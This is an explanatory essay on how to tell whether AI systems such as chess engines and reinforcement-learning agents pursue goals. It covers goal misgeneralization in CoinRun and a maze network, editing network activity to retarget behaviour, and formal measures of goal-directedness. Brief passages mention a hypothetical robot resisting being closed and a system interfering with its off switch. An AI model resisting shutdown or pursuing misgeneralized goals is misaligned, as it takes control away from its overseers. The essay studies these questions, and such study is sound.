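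A plain minimax program with a hand-written evaluation function is close to the clean end of the spectrum. Leela is messier, and its policy without search is messier still. One possible reason, which Carlsmith suggests, is that varied environments favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours local heuristics. A chess program faces that kind of pressure. Messiness doesn't make a system safe, though, since humans are messy and, as Carlsmith notes, still seek power.

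### Four things people call the goal

People who disagree about an engine's goal may be talking about different things: the purpose its designers had, the signal that trained it, the estimate it learned, or the end state its behaviour reaches. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use IBM's Deep Blue as an example in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue's engineers wanted to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov so that they would become famous, win promotion and advance their field. Deep Blue, rather than its engineers, searched the tree of moves and steered the game, but it did not want them to be famous.

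Reinforcement learning encourages people to identify the goal with the training signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses the field's "reward hypothesis" that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising expected total reward. It interprets this partly as the claim that a reward signal can express any goal a designer might have in mind. Even if that is true, it does not follow that the trained program pursues the reward.

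*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a program can learn to do something other than what it was rewarded for. The program was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else scored. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ran past it to the end of the level.

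The program had learned both a policy, which chose the moves, and a value estimate, which had helped to train the policy. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so a program that pursued high estimates would have stopped there or come back. The character went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

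| | Leela | WorstFish | CoinRun program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' purpose | A strong, free engine | An opponent that is hard to lose to | To test whether the program would still fetch a coin in a new place |
| Training signal | Game results and the search's choices | Data from engines that play to win | 10 points for the coin |
| Learned estimate | Expected result of the game | Stockfish's score | Highest beside the end wall |
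| End state | Opponent checkmated | WorstFish checkmated | As far right as possible |

The CoinRun result shows that finding a value estimate somewhere in a trained system is not enough to establish what the system pursues. The result does not apply directly to Stockfish, whose search uses the evaluation function at every move.

### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained fifteen networks to solve mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of them. The network has 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a small picture of the maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, and staying put. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10, and the cheese was always in the five-by-five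 block of squares in the top right corner.

When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and headed for the top right corner in others. They studied about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The network was less likely to go to the cheese as each of these distances increased.

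The straight-line distance to the cheese should not matter to an efficient maze-solver, which has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, much like Carlsmith's cookie jar. The evidence for this is slight, since leaving out straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%. They also conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. A single preference that traded closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner could produce similar statistics, so the number of goals depends partly on how one counts them.

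About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They tested the 11 channels with *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input. In 200 mazes, they replaced the values in these channels with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

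Mini and colleagues then changed one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network, setting it to +5.5 in channel 55. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not work for every square, and it worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. They measured success by the average probability of each step along the direct path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

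The researchers describe the result as retargeting a goal, but it could equally be a change of belief, since the edited network behaves as if the cheese were somewhere else. A person who goes to the wrong cupboard because someone lied about where the biscuits are still wants biscuits. In another experiment, they measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference from its activity as it ran. This usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A clearer case of a changed goal would be a network that still represented the cheese's location but went to something else.

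Another of their edits comes closer to this. They added the network's activity from a version of the maze with a path to the extreme top right, which made the network more likely to head for the corner. They suggest that the edit raised the corner's priority, but that activity also carries information about where the paths are, so the same doubt applies.

### Work since the maze study

An agent that misses its target may have a different goal, or it may only be wrong about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the difficulty of telling these apart by studying GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, as it moves around a grid. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover the model's map of the grid. They then judged the model's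 moves against both that map and the real grid.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how a program's training history shapes what it later pursues. They trained 108 programs to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained 96 of them again, most with a different object. They then offered each program 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first. For each program, they used the results from some of the pairs to calculate an Elo score for every object. The scores correctly predicted which object the program would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, although training had not required the programs to be this consistent.

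The programs also remained somewhat attracted to features of the first object after training on the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. Their program, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature a program pursues may therefore depend on details of the network and its training images. Brown and Young trained each program only once, with one kind of network, so their results are not enough to tell whether it does.

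Their scores summarise what the programs chose, and nobody has found the scores written inside the networks. Abel and Ho describe this kind of difference with two terms from linguistics, syntax and semantics. The syntax of a goal is the form in which a system or its designer represents it, such as a reward or value function. Its semantics is what that form means, which they take to be a preference among policies. An evaluation function belongs to the syntax, and two programs can use the same one but have opposite preferences, as Stockfish 14 and WorstFish do.

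Very different functions can also express the same preference. For example, a runner training for a marathon might reward herself for each improvement on the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and then improving. A matching penalty for slower days removes this incentive, and her best policy is then the same as if she cared only about the marathon.

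Some preferences can't be captured by the usual kind of reward function, in which the reward depends only on the most recent experience. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem to this effect. For example, a coach might accept a player who attacks in both of two recurring positions, or defends in both, but not one who attacks in one and defends in the other. Suppose attacking earns a₁ in the first position and a₂ in the second, defending earns d₁ and d₂, and the positions come up equally often whatever the player does. The acceptable policies earn a₁ + a₂ and d₁ + d₂, and the mixed ones earn a₁ + d₂ and d₁ + a₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the mixed ones. The coach could still get the desired result with a reward that took the player's earlier choice into account.

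## Agency as a useful way to predict a system

An opponent who knows nothing about a chess engine's code can still predict a good deal about the game by assuming that the engine is trying to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on this fact. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent could try to predict a chess computer's next move.

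From the *physical stance*, she applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. In principle she could trace the electricity from her typed move through every circuit to the printed reply, but in practice this stance is mostly useful for predicting breakdowns, such as that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

From the *design stance*, she predicts what the machine will do by working through the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. Her prediction will be right unless the machine malfunctions.

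A chess player who takes the *intentional stance* toward a computer opponent attributes goals and information to it and predicts that it will make the most rational move given them. If she has left her queen undefended, she expects to lose it. Her prediction depends on which goals and information she attributes. For example, the computer's best move might be different if it has information about her weakness for trading knights for bishops than if it has information only about the positions of the pieces.

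An intentional prediction of a chess program's move can fail because the program has a flaw, because several moves are equally good, or because the opponent making the prediction is too weak to find the best one. People are usually too weak to find Stockfish's best move, so they can rarely predict what it will play, but they can be almost certain that it will win.

Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had become too complex even for their designers to predict from the design stance. That is less true today, since anyone can download a second copy of Stockfish and run it on the same position. The user learns the engine's move this way, but not what its moves have in common.

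### Why Dennett asks for nothing more

Dennett argued in 1971 that it makes no difference to the prediction whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. Someone who prefers to speak of its "information-store" and "goal-specifications" will do the same calculation and get the same result. Choosing a stance is a practical matter, and the same person can use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

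In this early position, Dennett defined an *intentional system* as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and left open whether the system really has them. He admitted that such explanations are incomplete, because they assume rationality without explaining it. He compared them to a loan of intelligence, which a theorist must repay by describing a mechanism that produces the intelligent behaviour. A successful intentional prediction therefore does not support any particular theory of the mechanism. For example, correctly predicting that Stockfish will capture a free queen does not show that it searches.

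Ten years later, Dennett took a stronger position in *True Believers*. He held that belief is perfectly objective but can be discerned only by someone who takes the intentional stance. On his view, any system whose behaviour this stance reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense, and there is no further fact to look for. This position lies between realism and interpretationism. A realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which observers can make good guesses. An interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging.

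One objection to attributing agency whenever it helps prediction is that this is arbitrary, since people find all sorts of stories useful. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. An Earthling overhears one side of a telephone call and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian can predict the same event by calculating the path of every particle, but the Earthling's success will seem miraculous to it because it has missed a pattern that holds across many different physical histories. For example, if one road had been closed, the driver would have taken another and the car would still have arrived.

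Chess engines show this kind of pattern. Stockfish will still take the queen if it is moved to a different computer, even though many physical details change.

In a later essay, "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued more precisely that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Suppose an engine makes 40 moves in a game, with 30 legal moves each time. Without any knowledge of chess, recording its moves takes 40 × log₂ 30, or about 196 bits. If the assumption that it plays to win narrows each choice to two equally likely moves, the record takes only 40 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to state the assumption and the chess knowledge needed to apply it. The saving does not depend on anyone's taste, and over many games it will far exceed those fixed bits.

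### Every behaviour maximises something

The complexity of a description matters because some goal can always be found that fits the behaviour. Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, against a common argument that advanced AI will pursue goals. The argument relies on theorems in decision theory that do not establish that a competent AI system will have a goal in the ordinary sense. They show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain rules acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of these rules excludes circular preferences: someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit.

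The conclusion doesn't follow, because a utility function can depend on the whole history h of what a system does:

**U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the system would in fact take, and 0 otherwise**

A program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order maximises this function perfectly. So does a creature that just twitches on the ground. That example comes from AI Impacts, a research group that discussed Shah's argument. Fitting some utility function therefore cannot distinguish Stockfish from the alphabetical program.

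McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for beliefs and goals together. They describe a system by how it responds to every possible series of inputs, and interpret it by assigning it a belief about its environment and an event it is trying to bring about. An interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour would be the best possible way to bring about that event in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. Any deterministic system also has one under which no other behaviour would be as good, because the system is taken to believe that ever acting differently would permanently end its chance of success.

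Nobody would find that interpretation helpful, but the framework provides no way to rank it below a sensible one. McGregor and colleagues call this a crucial gap, since Dennett's idea was that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

One way to fill the gap is to require that attributing a goal to a system help us predict something new. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, also by Shah, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically, one using minimax and the other looking up each move in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program will still play perfectly, but the lookup program will lose. Assuming that a program is trying to win therefore predicts only the minimax program's behaviour in the new game.

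The comparison slightly favors the minimax program, because someone has to give it the new rules. But the program can accept new rules, which the table has no way to do. The trivial utility function also fails this test, since it predicts nothing until someone already knows what the system will do.

A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts the original argument but proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when it is useful to model it as the pursuit of a utility function. This is close to Dennett's view. The difficulty is measuring how useful such a model is.

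### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the question into a contest between two kinds of description. A *device* description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description gives a goal and derives the outputs by working out how to achieve it. If the two kinds are equally probable to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

**P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)**

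where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behaviour, and D is the corresponding figure for the device descriptions.

The experiment tests this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device reacts only to what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. Each agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a best step towards it. The numbers below are −ln D and −ln A, so a lower number means a better fit.

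| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the direct route, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent (e<sup>6.85</sup>). The clumsy route gives even higher odds, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there. A system can therefore be far from optimal and still count as an agent.

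The results also depend on which agents are included in the comparison. On another path, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then changed course for another. The device score was 64.49. Agents with one fixed goal scored 92.14, so the triangle would count as a device if they were the only agents included. Agents that could occasionally switch goals scored 30.30, which makes it an agent. Similarly, the experiment included no agent with the goal of avoiding walls, though one might describe the wall-following triangle that way.

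Orseau and colleagues suggest a more general version that gives a description ℓ bits long a prior weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. This largely rules out the trivial utility function, because a goal of doing exactly what the system does must specify that behaviour, which makes it no shorter than a device description.

Deciding how to count computation is harder. If it is ignored, a device description can include a planning program, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that program. If computation counts against device descriptions but not against agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving goals a smaller weight, such as 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>. No fact about the triangle determines the size of the correction, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

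McGregor and colleagues treat mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour, both of which can be correct. On that view, odds of 940 to 1 measure how much better one description predicts the behaviour than the other, not the chance that a hidden agent is present.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the contest with devices and compare a goal with random choice. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function U. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system that follows a policy π through a series of decisions, it can be written

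**MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ Σ ( ln π<sub>β</sub>(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]**

where

- s is the state in which the system makes a decision, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of actions available;
- π<sub>β</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to that action;
- β sets how good the hypothetical optimiser is, from 0 (random) to infinity (perfect), with negative values for one that tries to do badly;
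- Σ adds up the decisions, and E averages over what happens when the system follows its real policy π.

For a single decision, π<sub>β</sub>(a | s) is proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>, where U is the expected utility of the action. This is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, hence the term "maximum entropy". The hypothesis therefore assumes only the system's goal and how well the system achieves it.

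A mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, because the hypothetical mouse then also chooses correctly 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19.

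| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the top score because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching the cheese. WorstFish would likewise score well on a utility function that rewards winning. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could multiply the score by −1 for systems that do worse than chance.

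Doubling every utility doesn't change MEG, since halving β compensates. The score is zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect, and it tends to be lower for easy goals. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and measured policies that were optimal for each size. The scores fell because more policies would have done well on the easier task, so success was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming at the target.

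When nobody knows a system's goal, one can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behavior. But any deterministic system gets a perfect score for the goal of taking its own actions, which could make the measure trivial again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the user choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and leaving out the system's actions. This takes some care in chess, because a record of all the positions in a game reveals every move. A utility function over such records could therefore make the alphabetical program look perfectly goal-directed. Allowing the function to depend only on the result of the game would prevent this.

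The measure also depends on the situations in which the system runs. In the levels that trained the CoinRun program, for example, "get the coin" and "go right" would predict its behaviour about equally well, and only a changed level can distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how a system responds to such interventions, or how its network works inside, may help tell true goals from spurious ones.

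### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples involve a mouse in a grid with no cheese, or a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move. In both cases random behaviour is as good as any other, so they worry that all behaviour counts as optimal. These examples do little to undermine MEG, which correctly gives both a score of zero.

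Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. Given any goal described by a list of conditions, one can add a condition to get a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour.

Other agents make the problem harder. If two mice race for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Methods exist for solving such problems, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for chess engines because chess also has two players.

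Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help much, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since the tasks only involved sorting data points into groups. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, found the cheese's position encoded in their maze network's activity and changed the network's route by editing that activity.

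Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well the model someone has chosen fits the system. A defender can accept this without calling the result arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but each case has a right answer. Likewise, once someone has specified the mouse's options, the utility function and the situations to count, MEG is 0.19 whoever calculates it.

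What to specify often depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Someone who worries that a system will interfere with its off switch should include the state of the switch among the variables. To distinguish between two proposed goals, an experimenter can look for a situation where they would lead to different actions, such as offering the mouse bread. For chess, she can treat a fixed opponent policy as part of the environment, although the score will then apply only to play against that opponent. Some ambiguity about the goal will remain after any finite number of tests, as it does with people.

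Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather observe how behaviour develops in realistic multi-agent simulations.

### "Computers don't want"

In *Computers Don't Want*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) rejects talk of machine goals altogether. He points out that a computer follows simple instructions, which can still produce behaviour that nobody can foresee. By Rice's theorem, for example, no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output has a given non-trivial property. But Fortnow warns that our failure to understand a program is not evidence that it has desires. He considers apparently goal-oriented behaviour a property of a system's training, and says that treating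 the system as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

Readers replied that a system can follow instructions at a low level and still be an agent at a higher one. If human brains also work by computation, the same argument would show that people want nothing. This reply seems right, though incomplete. Stockfish reliably finds ways to win by executing instructions. The fact that training produced the behaviour doesn't count against a goal either, just as the fact that evolution produced hunger doesn't show that nobody wants food.

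The warning about ignorance is more convincing. Shah similarly suggests in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that we may be using "it's pursuing a goal" as a default model for anything impressive that we don't understand, and then trusting that model in extreme situations where we should be much less certain. This worry applies to Dennett's 1971 defence of the intentional stance, which relied partly on chess computers being too complex to predict in other ways. It applies less to the argument from patterns, because a Stockfish developer who understands every line of the search can still usefully predict that the engine will take a free queen.

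### A thermostat, an engine and a policy without search

Dennett considers a thermostat about the simplest artefact to which one can apply the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case between agent and device, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so attributing a goal makes the description almost no simpler. MEG doesn't compare the goal description with a device description, so a thermostat that always makes the uniquely best choice between on and off gets the maximum score of 0.69 per decision.

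A chess engine's moves can provide more evidence of a goal. With thirty legal moves, the maximum score for one decision is ln 30, or 3.40. The score would often be lower if the utility function counted only the result, because several moves may be equally good. If ten of the thirty moves keep a win, a correct prediction that the engine will choose one of them gives a score of ln 30 − ln 10, or 1.10. Evidence still accumulates quickly over a game, and no device description of comparable length would predict the engine's moves nearly as well.

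Removing the search makes surprisingly little difference to how useful it is to treat the program as an agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well without tree search. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The same is true of Leela's policy. From the intentional stance, Leela with and without search are two players of different strength. The differences appear in the weaker player's blunders, which an opponent may learn to predict from the design stance, and in games with altered rules, which a policy has no way to take in.

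The intentional stance also limits which goals to attribute to a system. Someone who attributes the goal and knowledge of Omohundro's robot to Stockfish will wrongly expect it to resist when its user closes the program. She will predict its behavior better if she attributes to it only the goal of winning the current game and information about chess. Dennett noted in 1971 that the rationality of a machine built just for playing chess is "pinched and artificial".

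## Agency as a matter of how the system itself is organised

The intentional stance applies equally well to any two systems that behave alike, whatever their internal workings. Many philosophers and psychologists think that agency depends on those workings, or on how the system came to have them. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, for example, distinguishes systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. Other accounts set different conditions. These accounts can be compared by applying each to the full AlphaZero engine, including its network, its tree search and its history of self-play. Most of them were not designed for game-playing programs, so it takes some work to determine what each implies about AlphaZero.

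### Beliefs and desires as causes

The standard philosophical account of action comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Suppose a chess player offers her opponent a draw. On Davidson's account, she does so for a reason if:

1. she wants, or otherwise favours, doing things of a certain kind, such as securing half a point;
2. she believes that offering a draw is a thing of that kind;
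3. this desire and this belief cause her to make the offer.

The third condition distinguishes the reason she acted on from others she merely had. She may also want to please her opponent, and believe that a draw would please him, without this influencing her. As the philosopher Petersson describes the picture, inner states both cause an intentional action and, at least in a thin sense, rationalise it.

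Davidson later saw that the cause also has to work in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the movement and would justify it, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

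AlphaZero does well on the causal condition. The averages in its search tree determine where the visits go, and the visits determine the move. Whether any of this involves beliefs and desires is harder to say. Davidson himself would have said no, because he held that only creatures with language have beliefs. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses a less demanding test that the philosophers Newen and Starzak devised for animals. A system has beliefs if its informational states

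- are separate enough from its motivational states to combine with different ones, and can also combine with each other;
- have some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties;
- respond to new evidence, and group together information about the same object or kind of situation.

AlphaZero's model, the rules of chess, passes the first part of this test because the same rules would serve a program designed to lose. The value estimate does not pass, because it mixes a forecast with the designers' ranking of the results. The program passes the second part because it represents pieces and squares. It only partly passes the third, because the search averages change with every simulation, but tournament play does not change the network once training is finished.

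*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that a program that searches forward with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons, because it represents what its actions would lead to and how good those results would be, and such facts count in favour of an action, given the program's goals. Dung replies that this standard is too weak. The human brain uses motor representations that we can't reflect on or consciously experience, and if calculating outcomes were enough, movements that depend only on these might count as intentional. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify. AlphaZero can't reflect on its reasons, so although it can discover that a capture loses the queen, it can't assess whether that is a good reason to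 avoid the capture.

Butlin and Dung disagree about how much the word "reason" should require, not about what such a program does. No experiment on AlphaZero would settle that disagreement.

### What the system learned, and why it learned it

Fred Dretske wanted to know how the content of a thought could make a difference to behaviour. In his example, a soprano's high note shatters a glass, but the meaning of the words she is singing has nothing to do with it. An internal state might likewise cause a movement without its content being relevant. Dretske's answer was that content matters when it explains why the state came to control the movement. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

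1. Internal states of type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R state.
3. It learns this partly because R states are correlated with E.

Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Seeing one puts its visual system into a certain state, and because pellets taste good, this state comes to trigger pecking. The connection would not have formed if the state had been unrelated to pellets. A thermostat fails the second condition, that the connection be learned, because an engineer connected its temperature sensor to the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also fails because this response evolved. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should make something an agent when evolution and design do not. Butlin accepts the requirement without fully defending it, noting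 that it excludes thermostats and plants, and that agents should have some independence from what their designers knew.

AlphaZero meets all three conditions. Suppose a pattern of activity in its network occurs when the opponent's king is exposed. Training links the pattern to attacking moves because attacks on exposed kings tend to succeed. Researchers could check this by finding the pattern with a probe, changing it to see whether the move changes, and repeating both tests on copies of the network saved during training.

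Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern in the network, and training links this pattern to the label "panda" because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

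AlexNet's training was *supervised*, meaning that each example came with the correct answer. The network's answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a reward, and its outputs affect the situations it will face. Researchers in the field call all such systems agents, although *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* criticises them for having a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. Butlin thinks the name is usually accurate. On this view, a system is an agent if and only if learning helps to explain its outputs and the learning process is sensitive to *instrumental value*. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game.

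Q-learning, a common method, shows how a program can acquire this sensitivity. The program stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves this value some way towards what it has just found out, in proportion to the error

**R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)**

where R is the reward it received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there according to the stored values, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a program sacrifices a knight and its next move gives checkmate, for a reward of 1. All values start at zero, γ is 1, and the program corrects half of each error.

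| After game | Value of the sacrifice | Value of the mating move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The sacrifice itself never earns a reward, but its value rises because of what it leads to. AlexNet's training could not produce this effect.

AlphaZero meets Butlin's conditions for agency. Its training resembles supervised learning in that each position comes with two targets, the search's visit shares and the result of the game, but AlphaZero produced these targets itself. Its moves determined which positions came next, and its search followed moves into later positions. Monte Carlo control, a method that averages the total reward that followed each choice, also qualifies under Butlin's account, and AlphaZero's value output learns from final results in much the same way. AlphaZero learned everything except the rules, unlike a planner that only uses a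 model from its programmers, which has learned nothing and so does not meet the conditions. A copy of AlphaZero that has finished training still meets them, since its moves result from that training.

It is less clear whether AlphaZero's relatives are agents. Butlin denies that a network trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's behaviour is itself an agent. Leela's tournament networks learned from other Leela networks' games, so it is doubtful that they are agents by this standard. Stockfish's network learned from positions that Leela's network had scored. Stockfish's search is sensitive to instrumental value but its learning is not, and Butlin's conditions don't clearly settle whether such a system is an agent.

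Butlin accepts that history matters this much, and agrees that an exact replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. History matters because it can supply a standard of success. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Similarly, training that rewards results over whole games gives the system a goal, which its moves can serve well or badly. This explains why losing counts as a failure for AlphaZero. History is less useful for judging risk, because two programs that choose their moves in the same way are equally dangerous whatever their histories.

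### The devaluation experiment

A rat can't say what it believes or wants, so the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues looked for a test of its behaviour. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on

1. knowledge that the action brings about a certain outcome, and
2. the present worth of that outcome to the animal.

To test whether a rat presses a lever because it knows that pressing produces food, an experimenter can start delivering food whether or not the rat presses. If the rat was pressing for that reason, it should now press less.

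Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested for the second. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and in the same sessions in another. The researchers then made one of the foods unpleasant by pairing it with illness. For half the rats this was the food they had worked for, and for the others it was the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

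Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't account for the difference. The rats got no food during the test, so they couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have learned separately that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad, and then combined the two.

Later experiments add further checks. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats ate sucrose pellets for half an hour and were then injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The researchers repeated this over three days. After a test without food, they ran a second one in which pressing produced pellets again, to confirm that the aversion had worked. Without this check, continued pressing could have meant that the rat still liked the pellets. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a design in which each rat works for two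 foods and only one is devalued, so researchers can compare how the same rat behaves for each.

Psychologists call it a habit when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Adams found in 1982 that long training could produce this habit. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less once the food had lost its value, but after 500 they kept pressing. An animal can have a habit and still act on the food's current value in other ways. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to the food pressed the lever as often as rats without one, but went to the food tray less. Some of them had received a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and these rats pressed just as often even when pressing produced the food that had made them ill.

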